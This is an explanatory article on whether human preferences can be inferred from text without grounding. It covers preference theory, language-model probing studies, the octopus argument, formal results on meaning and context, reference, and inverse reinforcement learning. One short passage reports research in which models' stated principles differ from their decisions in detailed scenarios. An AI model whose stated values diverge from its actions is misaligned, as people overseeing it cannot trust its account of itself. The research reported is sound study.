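# How much human preference information is implicit in text, and whether it can be extracted without grounding

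## What it means for text to contain human preferences

A preference is a person's or group's ranking of outcomes or actions, such as tea over coffee, a window seat over an aisle seat, or a fine over a prison term. Much of what people write contains some evidence of such rankings. Large language models, which learn to predict text by training on enormous collections of it, pick up some of this evidence. How much they pick up matters for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people want, because a system that had already learned a good deal from text about what people want would need less instruction. The question also bears on an older dispute in philosophy and cognitive science over whether anything that has experienced the world only through words can learn what the words stand for.

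In a 2020 interview with 80,000 Hours, *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell said that books inform readers about the preferences of individuals and of humans in general. Novels show characters making choices, sometimes with their motives explained. In his view, a machine could use such material to build a general prior, a starting estimate of what people want, and then correct it for each person it deals with.

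### Stated, revealed and endorsed preferences

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, of the form "A prefers X to Y". It is subjective because it belongs to someone, unlike the claim that X simply is better than Y. It is comparative because it evaluates one thing relative to another, which a word like "good" does not do by itself.

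Suppose a woman tells her colleagues that she would rather cycle to work than drive, but she drives four days out of five. Cycling is her stated preference, and driving is her revealed preference, the one an observer would infer from what she does. She also has a preference that she would endorse on reflection. The philosopher Richard Arneson described such "ideally considered" preferences as the ones a person would have after thorough deliberation, while calm, fully informed and making no errors of reasoning. On reflection, she might still prefer cycling, or she might conclude that she wants a job nearer home. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, there seems to be no easy way to work out what anyone's ideally considered preferences are.

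Statements tend to drift towards ideals and socially desirable answers. Choices can seem like stronger evidence, and in 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference by choice alone, without reference to mental states. But a choice can mislead an observer who does not know the reason for it. In one of the encyclopedia's cases, a dinner guest, Erna, declines the last apple in the basket, though she would have taken it had there been an orange as well. Her ranking of "apple" against "nothing" seems to have reversed, but one written sentence about politeness could explain why. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (Iason Gabriel, 2020) adds that behaviour gives reliable information only about choices people encounter in real life. In writing, people also argue about wars, inheritances and afterlives that they will never have to choose between.

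Reflective preferences raise a different difficulty, because they may not exist until someone reflects. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) takes this view of preferences in unfamiliar situations. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) goes further and treats all preferences as things people construct from their values, norms and reasons. If that is right, the most useful thing in a body of text may be the reasons people give, since a reader could use them to reach a judgment that nobody had written down.

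### Why predicting text rewards tracking what people want

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one) given the tokens before it, written *p*(*x*ᵢ | *x*₁ … *x*ᵢ₋₁). *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) describes how training compares the model's prediction with the token that came next, then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make that token more likely in that context. Repeating this over hundreds of billions of words or more produces a base model.

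Developers turn a base model into a chat model by training it further on demonstrations of good replies, on human feedback and on other rewards. Feedback usually begins with preference labels: a person reads two replies to the same prompt and marks the better one. A reward model learns from many such labels to give each reply a score *r*. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, use the standard formula, in which the probability that people prefer reply *y*₀ to reply *y*₁ for prompt *x* is

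P(*y*₀ preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*(*x*, *y*₀) − *r*(*x*, *y*₁))).

The predicted chance that a person prefers one reply to another is 50 per cent when their scores are equal and about 88 per cent when the first leads by two points. The chat model is then trained to produce replies that score highly.

A base model gets only text, without preference labels, but text is hard to predict without some estimate of what the writer wants. A review that begins "The zip broke on the second day" will probably not end by recommending the coat. The next line of a quarrel depends on what each side wants, and an apology has to name what bothered the other person.

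Andreas (2022) argues in *Language Models as Agent Models* that writers form intentions from their beliefs and desires, and write to carry them out. A corpus contains only the resulting text, but the same beliefs and desires shape a whole document, so a model that estimates them from the first half will predict the second half better. Andreas tested this on an invented encyclopedia in which a third of the writers believed one set of statements, a third believed another set, and a third believed both. A small language model trained from scratch on 10,000 of their articles, with no author labels, still learned to track authorship. A probe, which is a simple classifier applied to the model's internal activations, identified the type of writer partway through an article with 98 per cent accuracy. These writers had beliefs but no desires, so the experiment supports the claim about desires only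 by analogy.

In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a text-only base model on 82 million Amazon reviews without showing it any star ratings. One of the model's 4,096 units came to track whether the reviewer was pleased. A cut-off on that unit alone sorted film reviews into favourable and unfavourable with 92.3 per cent accuracy, and fixing the unit at one extreme or the other made the model write mostly praise or mostly complaint. However, liking or disliking one product is a crude sort of preference, and the model had learned it from product reviews. On reviews of local businesses, its accuracy soon stopped improving, however many labelled examples the researchers added. They attributed this partly to qualities like hospitality and atmosphere, which matter in reviews of restaurants but not in reviews of products.

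### The forms preferences take in writing

| Form | Example | What it mainly bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit statement | "I'd rather cycle than drive." | Stated preference |
| Report of a choice | "We took the car again." | Revealed preference, at second hand |
| Evaluative word | "a grim, overpriced hotel" | Attitude to one thing, with a ranking implied |
| Reason or regret | "I wish I had visited him sooner." | Preference endorsed on reflection |
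| Norm or complaint | "You don't read other people's letters." | A group's ranking of actions |
| Vote attached to a post | Forty votes for one answer, three for another | A community's ranking of texts |

A report of a choice is weaker evidence than the choice itself, because the writer decided it was worth mentioning. This selection causes reporting bias, a difference between how often things happen and how often people write about them.

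All of these forms appear in the web pages from which developers build training corpora. In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) sorted a sample of 200 billion tokens into 24 formats, including user reviews, comment sections, personal blogs, question-and-answer forums and creative writing. These formats suggest where to look for preference information, but counting them does not measure it, since a page of legal notices can also contain many prohibitions. How much of this material reaches a model depends on the developers' filters. One popular filter, which selects pages for educational value, cuts the share of pages about entertainment from 8.1 to 1.6 per cent and the share about social life from 4.8 to 1.3 per cent, while more than doubling the share about health.

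Votes differ from the other forms because they are recorded separately from the text. A model trained only on the words of a post may never receive them, so researchers have matched votes to posts and used them as preference labels. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell et al., 2021) paired Reddit comments by their upvotes and also used Wikipedia edits that reverted vandalism. Wang and colleagues collected about 15 million pairs from the question-and-answer site StackExchange. In a smaller trial, they trained a text-only model on 800,000 pairs from each of several sources and tested how often it picked the one of two chatbot replies that real users had preferred. Its accuracy was 62.8 per cent with StackExchange votes, 62.9 with votes from the mathematics board alone, and 55.1 with Reddit votes, compared with 50 for guessing. Upvotes on the mathematics board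 therefore carry some information about which replies other people prefer in conversation, but not very much.

A text can contain a preference either because someone states it or because the text has features that predict how people will rank it. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, studied the second case with 317 million judgments that people had already made on 2.8 million texts (votes, acceptances and prizes). They tried to predict the judgments from written criteria and automatic checks, and then with a text-only model trained directly on the texts and judgments. In coding, mathematics, journalism and law, the criteria and checks recovered at least 85 per cent of the preference that the full model could predict. In humour, creative writing and peer review, they recovered 61 to 85 per cent. The shortfall tended to grow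 with the number of people judging. Spangher and colleagues don't call it tacit knowledge, because they ruled out only some other explanations. But it suggests that a story can hold information about what readers like that no reader has put into words, although extracting that information required people's judgments as well as the stories.

### Grounding

The psychologist Stevan Harnad gave the worry about learning from words alone its standard form in his 1990 paper *The Symbol Grounding Problem*. He asked readers to imagine learning Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, where every definition leads only to more Chinese characters. Someone who already speaks another language might just manage it by drawing on that language and on experience of the world, as cryptologists do when they decipher ancient scripts. Harnad thought the task impossible for a learner with no language at all,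 and a computer that only manipulates symbols is in much the same position.

Harnad's solution was to tie elementary words to the senses. A learner sees many horses, extracts the features that distinguish them from mules and donkeys, and applies the name "horse" to whatever has those features. Definitions of the form "an X is a Y that is Z" can then connect other words to the senses indirectly. Even in Harnad's scheme, then, a learner can get many meanings from text, provided that some of the words are already tied to the senses.

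In general, grounding is a connection between words and what they stand for that does not run only through other words. Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish five uses of the term, three of which matter most for preferences. All three apply when the cyclist writes to a colleague, "The hill is too much for me in this heat." The words refer to a particular hill and a particular person. They also connect to a sensory experience for anyone who has cycled uphill in July. Whether the message is an excuse for lateness, a refusal or a request for a lift depends on a situation that the two colleagues share but the message doesn't describe. The other two uses cover links from words to other words, which are abundant in a corpus, and links from words to a stored database.

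Philosophers disagree about which of these a language model needs. Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that reference is the central one, because linking a word to an image inside the same system doesn't settle what the image represents. They argue that some models trained on human feedback can achieve reference, and that adding images is neither necessary nor sufficient. Harnad (2024), in *Language Writ Large*, still thinks what models lack is grounding in the senses, but he is surprised by how well ChatGPT does without it and guesses that regularities in language itself partly compensate. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller used a thought experiment about an octopus tapping a telegraph cable to argue that a system cannot learn meaning from the form of language alone. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the field as still deeply divided over whether models understand what they read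 and write.

A model with no grounding might still predict quite reliably which of two described outcomes people would choose. The difficulty is in matching descriptions to actual objects. A household robot could learn from text that people hate losing keepsakes, but it would still have to tell a keepsake from rubbish on a particular desk.

### Four questions in one

The question of how much preference information text contains, and whether anyone can extract it without grounding, combines four questions that require different evidence.

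- Is the information in the text? Researchers can measure this in bits. If half of a set of film reviews are favourable, a person who has not opened a given review faces one bit of uncertainty about its verdict. The uncertainty that remains after reading is the conditional entropy. The single unit that Radford and colleagues found was right 92.3 per cent of the time, which leaves at most about 0.39 bits, so the text must supply at least 0.61. A better reader could only raise that figure.
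- Does a model acquire it? Text may hold a distinction that a given model misses. Even with votes to learn from, the smaller models that Wang and colleagues trained showed little or no improvement on several tests where larger ones kept getting better.
- Can people draw it out? This is elicitation, getting a model to show knowledge it already has. With only a dozen or so labelled sentences, a classifier on top of the Amazon-review model matched some earlier systems that had used thousands. A dozen examples are too few to teach sentiment from nothing, so they must mostly have served to locate it.
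- Do the words then pick out the right things in the world? A model can rank descriptions correctly and still misapply them, as with the keepsake on the desk.

A model can represent a preference without acting on it. Andreas's toy model could write like either camp of encyclopedia authors without being committed to either camp's beliefs, and a model that predicts an angry customer well need not take the customer's side. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) applies the economists' distinction between stated and revealed preferences to language models, comparing the principles they state in answer to general prompts with the decisions they make in detailed scenarios. A model that behaves badly may therefore still represent the relevant preference.

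The leading models of 2026 are poor evidence of what text alone supplies, because they also learn from images, tool use and feedback. If one of them judges that a guest who breaks a vase should offer to replace it, the judgment could come from novels, demonstrations or paid raters, and the answer does not show which. A text-only base model is a much better test, though human feedback can still affect it through the choice of training text. One web filter that Wettig and colleagues examined keeps pages that resemble a reference collection made up mostly of conversations with GPT-4, a chat model that OpenAI trained on human feedback. A base model trained on those pages learns from a selection that leans, if only slightly, towards what the people who gave that feedback liked.

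## Proofs about recovering meaning from text alone

Theorists can study what text alone supplies by imagining a learner with unlimited text, unlimited computing power and nothing else, which is a cleaner test than any real model provides. Since 2020, linguists and computer scientists have argued about what such a learner could work out, and in a few cases they have proved it. Nearly all of this work concerns meaning in general, but it bears on preferences because a reader who cannot tell what a sentence means will have trouble telling what its writer wants.

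### The octopus

In *Climbing towards NLU*, Bender and Koller (2020) imagine two English speakers, A and B, stuck on separate islands and chatting by telegraph. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and cannot see either island, but it is superb at statistics and in time can predict B's replies accurately. Then it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

The octopus can handle small talk. When A sends plans for a coconut catapult, it can reply "Cool idea, great job!" because B used to say that when A talked about ropes and nails. Bender and Koller argue that the octopus must fail when A, chased by a bear and holding only a couple of sticks, begs for advice, because it cannot connect "bear" or "stick" to anything. They gave a similar plea to GPT-2, a text-only base model, which produced "You're not going to get away with this!" Chat models now give usable advice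 in such cases, but most of them have learned from more than text.

Bender and Koller define form as anything observable in language, such as marks on a page or bytes in a file. They define meaning as the relation between these forms and what speakers intend to communicate, which lies outside language. On that definition a corpus contains forms and no meanings, but a learner might still be able to infer meanings from forms, as a tracker infers an animal's movements from its footprints. The claim that this is impossible depends on a further premise, that forms carry too little signal about intentions for any learner to infer those intentions, however much text it has.

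Bender and Koller support this premise with three cases. A model trained on all the Java code on GitHub, without ever seeing a program's output, could not be expected to run a program. A model trained on English text and a separate pile of unlabelled photographs could not count the jumping dogs in a picture. Dutch-speaking children who watch German television do not learn German from it. But they also allow that what the octopus learns reflects the islanders' intentions, and that public code includes unit tests, short checks in which programmers write down what a piece of code should produce. They answer that a learner could use the tests only if its designers had equipped it to recognise them.

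These concessions turn the argument into a question of degree. The octopus could presumably learn that B turns down coconut whenever there is fish. It would then predict this preference correctly, even though it couldn't identify a fish among other objects.

### Learning from assertions

*Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form* (Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues, 2021) takes up the point about unit tests. A programmer who writes `x = 3` and then `assert x == 3` is stating that `x` and `3` have the same value at that point in the program, and is probably right, since the test is meant to pass. English has rough equivalents, such as "This cat is the cat that Mary owns."

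They gave their imaginary learner an oracle, an idealised source of such statements that truthfully answers any question of the form "do these two expressions have the same value in this context?" The learner may ask finitely many questions about an expression before choosing a representation for it. A second program, which cannot consult the oracle, must then judge from two representations whether the expressions have the same value in a given context. If it always judges correctly, the learner has emulated the meanings of the language. No corpus is as informative as this oracle, so a learner that fails with the oracle would also fail with the assertions in a corpus.

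Merrill and colleagues proved that emulation is possible for any language in which an expression keeps one value wherever it can occur, as "2 + 6" is always 8 in arithmetic. The method is brute force:

1. List every possible string in a fixed order.
2. For a given expression, go down the list and ask the oracle about each string until one has the same value.
3. Use that string's position in the list as the representation.

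The search always ends, because every expression is itself on the list. Two expressions have the same value exactly when their searches stop at the same place on the list. The learner can therefore find out that "2 + 6" and "5 + 3" have the same value without ever learning what 8 is.

The method fails when an expression's value depends on context. Merrill and colleagues built a family of small programming languages, each with its own hidden number *m*. Every language has a function that reports whether a visible number *n* is less than *m*, and the learner has to determine when the function's output equals "True". If *m* is infinite, the oracle always answers yes. The learner has to stop asking at some point, say after the largest *n* it has asked about is 1,000. A language with *m* = 1,001 would have produced the same answers, so the learner forms the same representations for both languages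 and will be wrong about one of them from *n* = 1,001 onwards. Better questions don't help, because some finite *m* larger than every *n* queried always fits the answers so far. Emulation is therefore uncomputable for this family, even though anyone who knew *m* could easily read every program in the language.

People's statements of preference also shift with context. "The usual, please" and "I'll take the smaller one" refer to different things on different days. But the theorem requires the learner to perform perfectly over infinitely many contexts without knowing which values of *m* are likely. Merrill and colleagues note in a footnote that the impossibility disappears if *n* has an upper limit, since the learner can then find *m* by repeatedly halving the range, which takes about 20 questions for a limit of a million. They make no strong claims about natural language, though they expect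 it to be harder than code. The result rules out a general guarantee, but a learner might still usually be right about what phrases like "the usual" mean.

Asher, Bhar and colleagues (2023), in *Limits for learning with Language Models*, proved that a language model cannot learn the full meaning of "every", which has to hold for arbitrarily large collections, under certain assumptions about how the model spreads probability over longer and longer strings. This could matter for rules that people mean to apply without exception, as in the paper's example of a robot told to tighten every screw of a door. However, the proof doesn't depend on the model's lack of senses, because the difficulty is in generalizing from finitely many cases to infinitely many.

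### Reading entailment off probabilities

One sentence entails another if the second is true in every situation where the first is. For example, "I have two cats" entails "I have a cat". In *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022) proved that a reader who knew only the exact probability of every text could, in principle, tell which sentences entail which. The proof depends on an assumption about why people write what they write.

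Its simplest version assumes speakers who choose at random among all the sentences they believe. Write *p*(*xy*) for the probability that a text begins with sentence *x* followed by sentence *y*. Then *x* entails *y* exactly when

*p*(*xy*) = *p*(*xx*).

Suppose a speaker has *n* true sentences to choose from. The chance of saying *x* and then *y* is 1/*n*² if both are true, and zero otherwise. The chance of saying *x* twice is 1/*n*² if *x* is true, and zero otherwise. Averaged over everything speakers might believe, these two chances differ only if there are situations where *x* is true and *y* is false. If the averages are equal, there are no such situations, which means that *x* entails *y*.

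Nobody talks like that, so Merrill and colleagues also considered speakers who follow the principles of the philosopher Paul Grice and try to be informative while keeping things short. For them the test becomes

*p*(*xy*) / *p*(*x*$) = *p*(*yy*) / *p*(*y*$),

where $ marks the end of a text. Roughly, *x* entails *y* when adding *y* after *x* is as pointless as saying *y* twice.

A further theorem shows that any relation of meaning can be determined from exact text probabilities, as long as any two candidate meanings would give at least one text different probabilities. This is close to the opposite of Bender and Koller's premise. If what people want makes any difference to how often they write something, an ideal model's probabilities contain that difference. But the proof gives no procedure for finding it, and there may not be a practical one.

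Merrill and colleagues estimated that testing entailment between four-word sentences by counting how often they occur would take about 10¹⁰ sentences, roughly what GPT-3 was trained on, and that ten-word sentences would take about 10¹⁷. A language model can do better than counting because it generalises to sentences it has never seen. Merrill and colleagues still doubted that the models of the time would pass the test, partly because it depends on the probability of someone repeating a sentence word for word. People rarely do this, so training does little to make a model's estimate of that probability accurate.

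Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, then tried the test on real base and chat models, from GPT-2 to Llama 2. The main results came from the largest Llama 2 base model, whose probabilities distinguished entailment from non-entailment well above chance on four broad collections of human-labelled sentence pairs. Models that predicted text better generally did better at this too. They also tested copies of Pythia, a base model, saved at successive points in its training, and the ability rose sharply at around a billion tokens.

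The test worked in the opposite direction from the one predicted. The models gave entailed sentences a higher probability of coming next, although the theory says they should be unlikely because they add nothing. Merrill and colleagues found that in books, news, reviews and other ordinary writing, between 0.24 and 1.88 per cent of sentences were entailed by the five sentences before them. Speakers who never repeated themselves would produce such sentences at most about 0.001 per cent of the time, but people restate things, for example when explaining. For some constructions, such as those with "and" and "or", the predicted direction worked better.

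So a text-only model learns something about entailment, which counts against the strongest reading of the octopus argument. But the researchers needed pairs that people had already labelled to know which way to read the signal. If they had relied on the theory of the speaker alone, they would have called the entailed pairs unentailed. Inferring a person's goals from their behaviour poses a similar problem, because it depends on an assumption about how that person acts.

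### A ceiling on what one message can reveal

In *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language from Textual Corpora*, Cheng and Cotterell (2026) ask how often a reader can recover what a speaker means from the words alone. They write *M* for the speaker's intended meaning, *U* for the utterance, and *C* for the context that speaker and listener share, which includes everything other than the current utterance.

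Suppose a colleague writes, "I can't face the car tomorrow." She might want to cycle, take the bus, walk, get a lift or work from home. These five preferences are the possible values of *M*, and the sentence is *U*. Her reader knows that her bicycle is at the repair shop and that she lives twelve miles away, which is part of *C*.

The reader's remaining uncertainty about *M* after seeing *U* is the conditional entropy H(*M*|*U*), which splits into two parts:

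H(*M*|*U*) = H(*M*|*U*,*C*) + I(*M*;*C*|*U*).

The first term on the right is the uncertainty about *M* that even the intended recipient would still have. Cheng and Cotterell take it to be small, since people mostly understand each other. The second term is the information about *M* that the context adds once the words are known, and a reader who has only the words lacks all of it.

To turn uncertainty into a limit on accuracy, they use Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory. Let *k* be the number of possible meanings and *e* the probability that the reader's best guess is wrong. Then

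H(*M*|*U*) ≤ H₂(*e*) + *e* log₂(*k* − 1),

where H₂(*e*) = −*e* log₂ *e* − (1 − *e*) log₂(1 − *e*). The right-hand side counts what someone would have to tell the reader after the guess. H₂(*e*) is the number of bits needed, on average, to say whether the guess was right. If it was wrong, naming the correct answer from the remaining *k* − 1 takes at most log₂(*k* − 1) bits more.

If the five preferences were equally likely, the reader started with 2.32 bits of uncertainty. If the message leaves one bit, the inequality with *k* = 5 becomes 1 ≤ H₂(*e*) + 2*e*, which requires *e* to be at least about 0.17, so no reader can be right more than about 83 per cent of the time. The limit is 93 per cent if half a bit remains and 50 per cent if two bits remain.

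These figures are best cases. A reader reaches 83 per cent only if one preference stands out and the other four are equally unlikely. If the one bit of uncertainty is an even choice between cycling and the bus, no reader can do better than 50 per cent. The ceiling holds for any way of processing the words, including a perfect model trained on infinite text, because processing a message cannot add information about *M*. The inequality also holds if *M* is a preference the writer did not intend to reveal, rather than a meaning.

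Cheng and Cotterell checked the bound on artificial languages in which some symbols had fixed meanings and others worked like a cipher, fully decodable with the context but uninformative without it. Small neural networks given only the symbols stayed below the bound in every language. They then tested six models with 14 billion parameters or fewer on two sets of human data. Three models were trained only on text. The other three were also trained on images, and two of these were trained to follow instructions. In each case, they trained a small network to predict the intended meaning from the model's internal activations, so the tests measure what the activations contain, not how the model would respond to a prompt.

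Mandarin speakers often leave out a pronoun when the situation makes it obvious. After dinner with a friend, someone might ask "Have chewing gum?" to mean "Do you have chewing gum?" Cheng and Cotterell tested whether models could identify which of 12 pronouns a speaker meant, using 904,996 lines of television subtitles that each had exactly one pronoun, either spoken or dropped. They calculated a maximum score of about 0.93. A simple baseline that copies the pronoun if it is there and otherwise guesses "I" scored 0.85, and none of the models did much better.

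The high scores are a little misleading, because about 80 per cent of the lines contain the pronoun. On the lines that drop it, the baseline must be right only about a quarter of the time, and the ceiling would be about two-thirds. Cheng and Cotterell count 13 possible forms of utterance, one for each pronoun and one for a gap. If they calculated the ceiling from these forms alone, they ignored clues elsewhere in the line, and the ceiling may be too low. They also assume, but don't measure, that Chinese viewers recover the missing pronoun easily.

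More tellingly, the models trained on images did no better. Their training data included many pictures, but not the scene in which someone asked about the chewing gum. Grounding a model during training does not replace information about the situation in which someone is speaking.

In the other test, a speaker saw three coloured chips and described one so that a listener could pick it out. Cheng and Cotterell kept 38,975 rounds in which the listener had chosen correctly. The models received only the description, such as "Darkish red", and the trained network had to place the colour in a three-dimensional space, with each dimension scaled from 0 to 1. An answer counted as correct if it was within 0.2 of the true colour. The calculated ceiling was 0.70, and all six models stayed below it.

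This figure is less certain than the Mandarin one. To apply Fano's inequality to a continuous range of colours, Cheng and Cotterell divide the range into cells. If the true colour lies near the edge of a cell, an answer within the tolerance can fall in a neighbouring cell, but they argue that it must fall in the right one. They also had to estimate the remaining uncertainty with a classifier built on a language model's activations. It is safer to treat 0.70 as an estimate of how much "darkish red" leaves open than as a proven limit.

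### How far the ceiling reaches

The bound concerns one speaker's meaning in one utterance, but a language model usually reads more than that. Cheng and Cotterell's *C* includes the earlier conversation, much of which is written down in a corpus. If *T* is the written part of the context, a model that reads the whole document has uncertainty H(*M*|*U*,*T*), which can't be greater than H(*M*|*U*) and is often much smaller. If the colleague wrote on Monday that her bicycle was being repaired, a model that has read that message can rule out cycling. The model still lacks any context that nobody wrote down, such as the rain outside, a tone of voice or the twelve miles that both of them already know about.

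Several messages from the same person can help in the same way. Each may leave some uncertainty on its own, but separate complaints about the car, parking and petrol leave less when read together.

The preferences of a population are easier still to recover, because errors about individuals can cancel out. Suppose that 70 per cent of commuters would rather cycle and 30 per cent would rather drive, and that a model reading one message from each is right 80 per cent of the time, whichever they prefer. It will classify 62 per cent as cyclists, made up of 56 points from cyclists it reads correctly and 6 from drivers it misreads. Anyone who knows the error rate can work backwards from 62 to 70. With 10,000 messages, the estimate will usually be within two percentage points of the true figure.

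This works only under three conditions. Somebody has to know the error rate, which normally means checking some of the readings against what people actually wanted. The messages must carry some information about the preference, because averaging pure guesses yields nothing. And the people who write must resemble the people who don't. If contented drivers never mention their commute, collecting more messages from cyclists will not correct the total.

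The ceiling therefore matters most for an assistant that has to act on a single terse request from a stranger. It matters much less for learning from a corpus what people in general like and dislike.

### Whether the words refer

The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that knowing every relation among words would not settle what the words stand for. Suppose that in the sentence "Ana prefers tea to coffee", "tea" stood for coffee, "coffee" stood for tea, and "prefers" stood for a relation that holds between Ana and two drinks when she prefers the second to the first. The sentence would be true under this interpretation exactly when it is true under the ordinary one. With matching changes to "leaf", "bean", "brew" and the rest of the vocabulary, every sentence in the corpus would keep its truth value. The true sentences therefore fit both interpretations, and a learner who had only those sentences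 could not tell which drink to give Ana.

In conversation the difference would never show. It would show when a machine had to pour something.

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, accept that form does not determine reference, but deny that form is all a model gets. In their example, a logic student named Luke has read one sentence about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, the false claim that he proved arithmetic incomplete. Kurt Gödel proved this. When Luke texts the claim to a friend, he says something false about Peano. Although Luke's only substantial belief about Peano is actually true of Gödel, his word "Peano" still refers to Peano, because he got it from a community whose use of the name goes back to Peano. If ants happened to trace the same sentence in the sand, they would not be referring to anyone.

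Philosophers call this view externalism because it holds that something outside the speaker's head fixes reference. Putnam himself supplied one of the best-known cases for it, Twin Earth, an imaginary planet where the liquid in the rivers looks and behaves like water but has a different chemical make-up. Before anyone knew chemistry, people on the two planets could have written the same things about "water", but each community's word referred to its own liquid. A model trained on Earth's text gets words with Earth's history, so on this view "tea" in its output can refer to tea, even though the text would fit the swapped scheme equally well.

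This answers Putnam's puzzle about reference, but it gives a machine little help with the pouring. In another of Putnam's cases, many people can't tell an elm from a beech, yet their word "elm" still refers to elms because they defer to people who can. That doesn't help them find an elm to cut down. Mandelkern and Linzen carefully distinguish their question, whether a model's words refer, from Bender and Koller's, whether a model can learn what the relation of reference is.

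Mandelkern and Linzen do not claim to have shown that models' words refer. That depends on whether a model belongs to a community of speakers in the relevant sense, which they leave open. Saul Kripke, whose work they build on, thought that someone who picks up a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the person they heard it from. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) quotes this condition in its own defence of externalism about AI. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of LLMs are Meaningless*, argue that literal meaning requires certain intentions and that language models can't plausibly have them. Mandelkern and Linzen had already argued that the required intention may be very slight, the sort a small child has without any idea of what a speech community is. Ostertag (2025), in *Language Models and Externalism*, disputes an earlier step in their argument, denying that a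 word's history generally fixes its reference, even for people.

Others think reference requires more than a causal history but less than full human intention. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) objects that reference seems too thin if it requires only a causal chain from an object, through human usage and training data, to a model's output. Coelho Mollo and Millière require that a model's internal states carry information about the world, and that training selected those states because they carry it. They suggest that training on prediction alone may produce such states in some domains. On their account, whether a model's word "tea" refers to tea depends partly on facts about its training that researchers could investigate.

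In *On the referential capacity of language models*, a rejoinder to Mandelkern and Linzen posted in 2024 and published in June 2026, Baggio and Murphy object that the causal story covers only a narrow class of words, such as names like "Peano" and natural kinds like "water". The history of "democracy" or "love" leads back to concepts, which people build from bodily states, knowledge and action, rather than to an object that somebody once named. Words like "here", "now" and "us" need a speaker who has a location and belongs to a group. More fundamentally, Baggio and Murphy hold that only people refer, so Luke's message and the ants' trail differ only in what readers make of them. They also distinguish modelling other people's intentions from having intentions.

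They do see a drawback to denying reference altogether, since people want to be able to call a model's statements true or false. One solution they consider is to count the characters a model plays, but not the model itself, as members of the community.

The causal account doesn't fit much of the vocabulary of preference. A chain of usage could lead back to tea or to bicycles, but it is hard to say what object "cosy", "unfair", "rude" or "too much" would lead back to. If Baggio and Murphy are right, the history of their use can't give these words their meaning, and a model will use them properly only if it has acquired something like the concepts that people apply. Baggio and Murphy doubt that current models have the cognitive systems for that.

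## Inferring what writers want from what they write

Writing is a kind of behaviour, and people usually write for a reason. A tenant who sends her landlord a message about a broken boiler could have kept quiet or complained to a friend instead, so the message is evidence of what she wants. A corpus is therefore a large record of human behaviour, and extracting preferences from it is a case of the older problem of inferring people's goals from what they do.

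### Working backwards from behaviour

In reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function, which gives a number to each possible action in each situation, and an algorithm searches for the behaviour that earns the most reward. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from observed behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published one of the first papers on the method in 2000.

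More than one reward function always fits the observed behavior. Doubling every reward gives a different function, but this ambiguity is harmless because the ranking of actions stays the same. A man who carries an umbrella in the rain might dislike getting wet or might just like umbrellas, but an observer could find out which by watching him on dry days.

These ambiguities are manageable as long as the man is good at getting what he wants. People often aren't, so many methods assume only that they are noisily rational, meaning that the probability of picking an option rises exponentially with its value to the person. A noisily rational person usually picks the best option, sometimes a slightly worse one and hardly ever a terrible one. This assumption allows for occasional mistakes but not habitual ones, so someone who arrives late every morning because they always underestimate how long the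 drive to work takes would appear to want to be late.

### Splitting behaviour into goals and reasoning

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) asked what an observer could infer about a person without assuming anything about how rational that person is. They describe the person with a reward function *R*, which represents what the person wants, and a planner *p*, which turns those wants into actions and includes every bias and blind spot. The planner maps *R* to a policy π, a rule for what to do in each situation, so *p*(*R*) = π. The observer knows π completely and has to work out *p* and *R*.

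Suppose a tenant named Ruth writes to her landlord whenever the boiler is broken and never when it works. At least three odd explanations fit this pattern.

| Planner | Reward function |
|---|---|
| Rational: takes the action with the highest reward | 1 for writing when the boiler is broken and for silence when it works; 0 for anything else |
| Anti-rational: takes the action with the lowest reward | −1 for those same actions; 0 for anything else |
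| Indifferent: writes when the boiler is broken and stays silent when it works, whatever the reward | 0 for everything |

Each row predicts Ruth's behaviour perfectly, but none gives the landlord a reason to mend the boiler. In the rational row, for instance, she gets her full reward just by sending the message. The everyday explanation is that she wants a warm flat and expects the landlord to help. Her behaviour fits the opposite explanation equally well, that she wants a cold flat but perversely always does whatever will make it warmer. A landlord who believed this second explanation would leave the boiler broken.

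Any reward function fits any behaviour, because there is always a planner that produces the behaviour whatever the reward function is. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists usually do, doesn't solve this problem. They measured the complexity of a planner and reward function by the length of the shortest computer program that specifies both. Any such program must contain enough information to generate Ruth's behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour alone. The pairs in the table add only a few lines to that program, so they are among the simplest explanations. The mirror image differs from the everyday explanation by two minus signs, so simplicity can't separate those two either.

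The everyday explanation is probably longer than the ones in the table, because it has to specify how a person's reasoning goes wrong. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was apparently larger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's wants would have to separate them from quirks like this and measure each one. Armstrong and Mindermann argue this part of the case informally and present it as a conjecture. The proofs also assume a reasonable programming language, since anyone could invent a language in which the true explanation is very short.

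More data would not help, because the observer already knows what Ruth would do in every situation. A machine that does not know the true reward function also risks a serious mistake, because whatever it does, some reward function makes its choice at least half as bad as the worst possible mistake.

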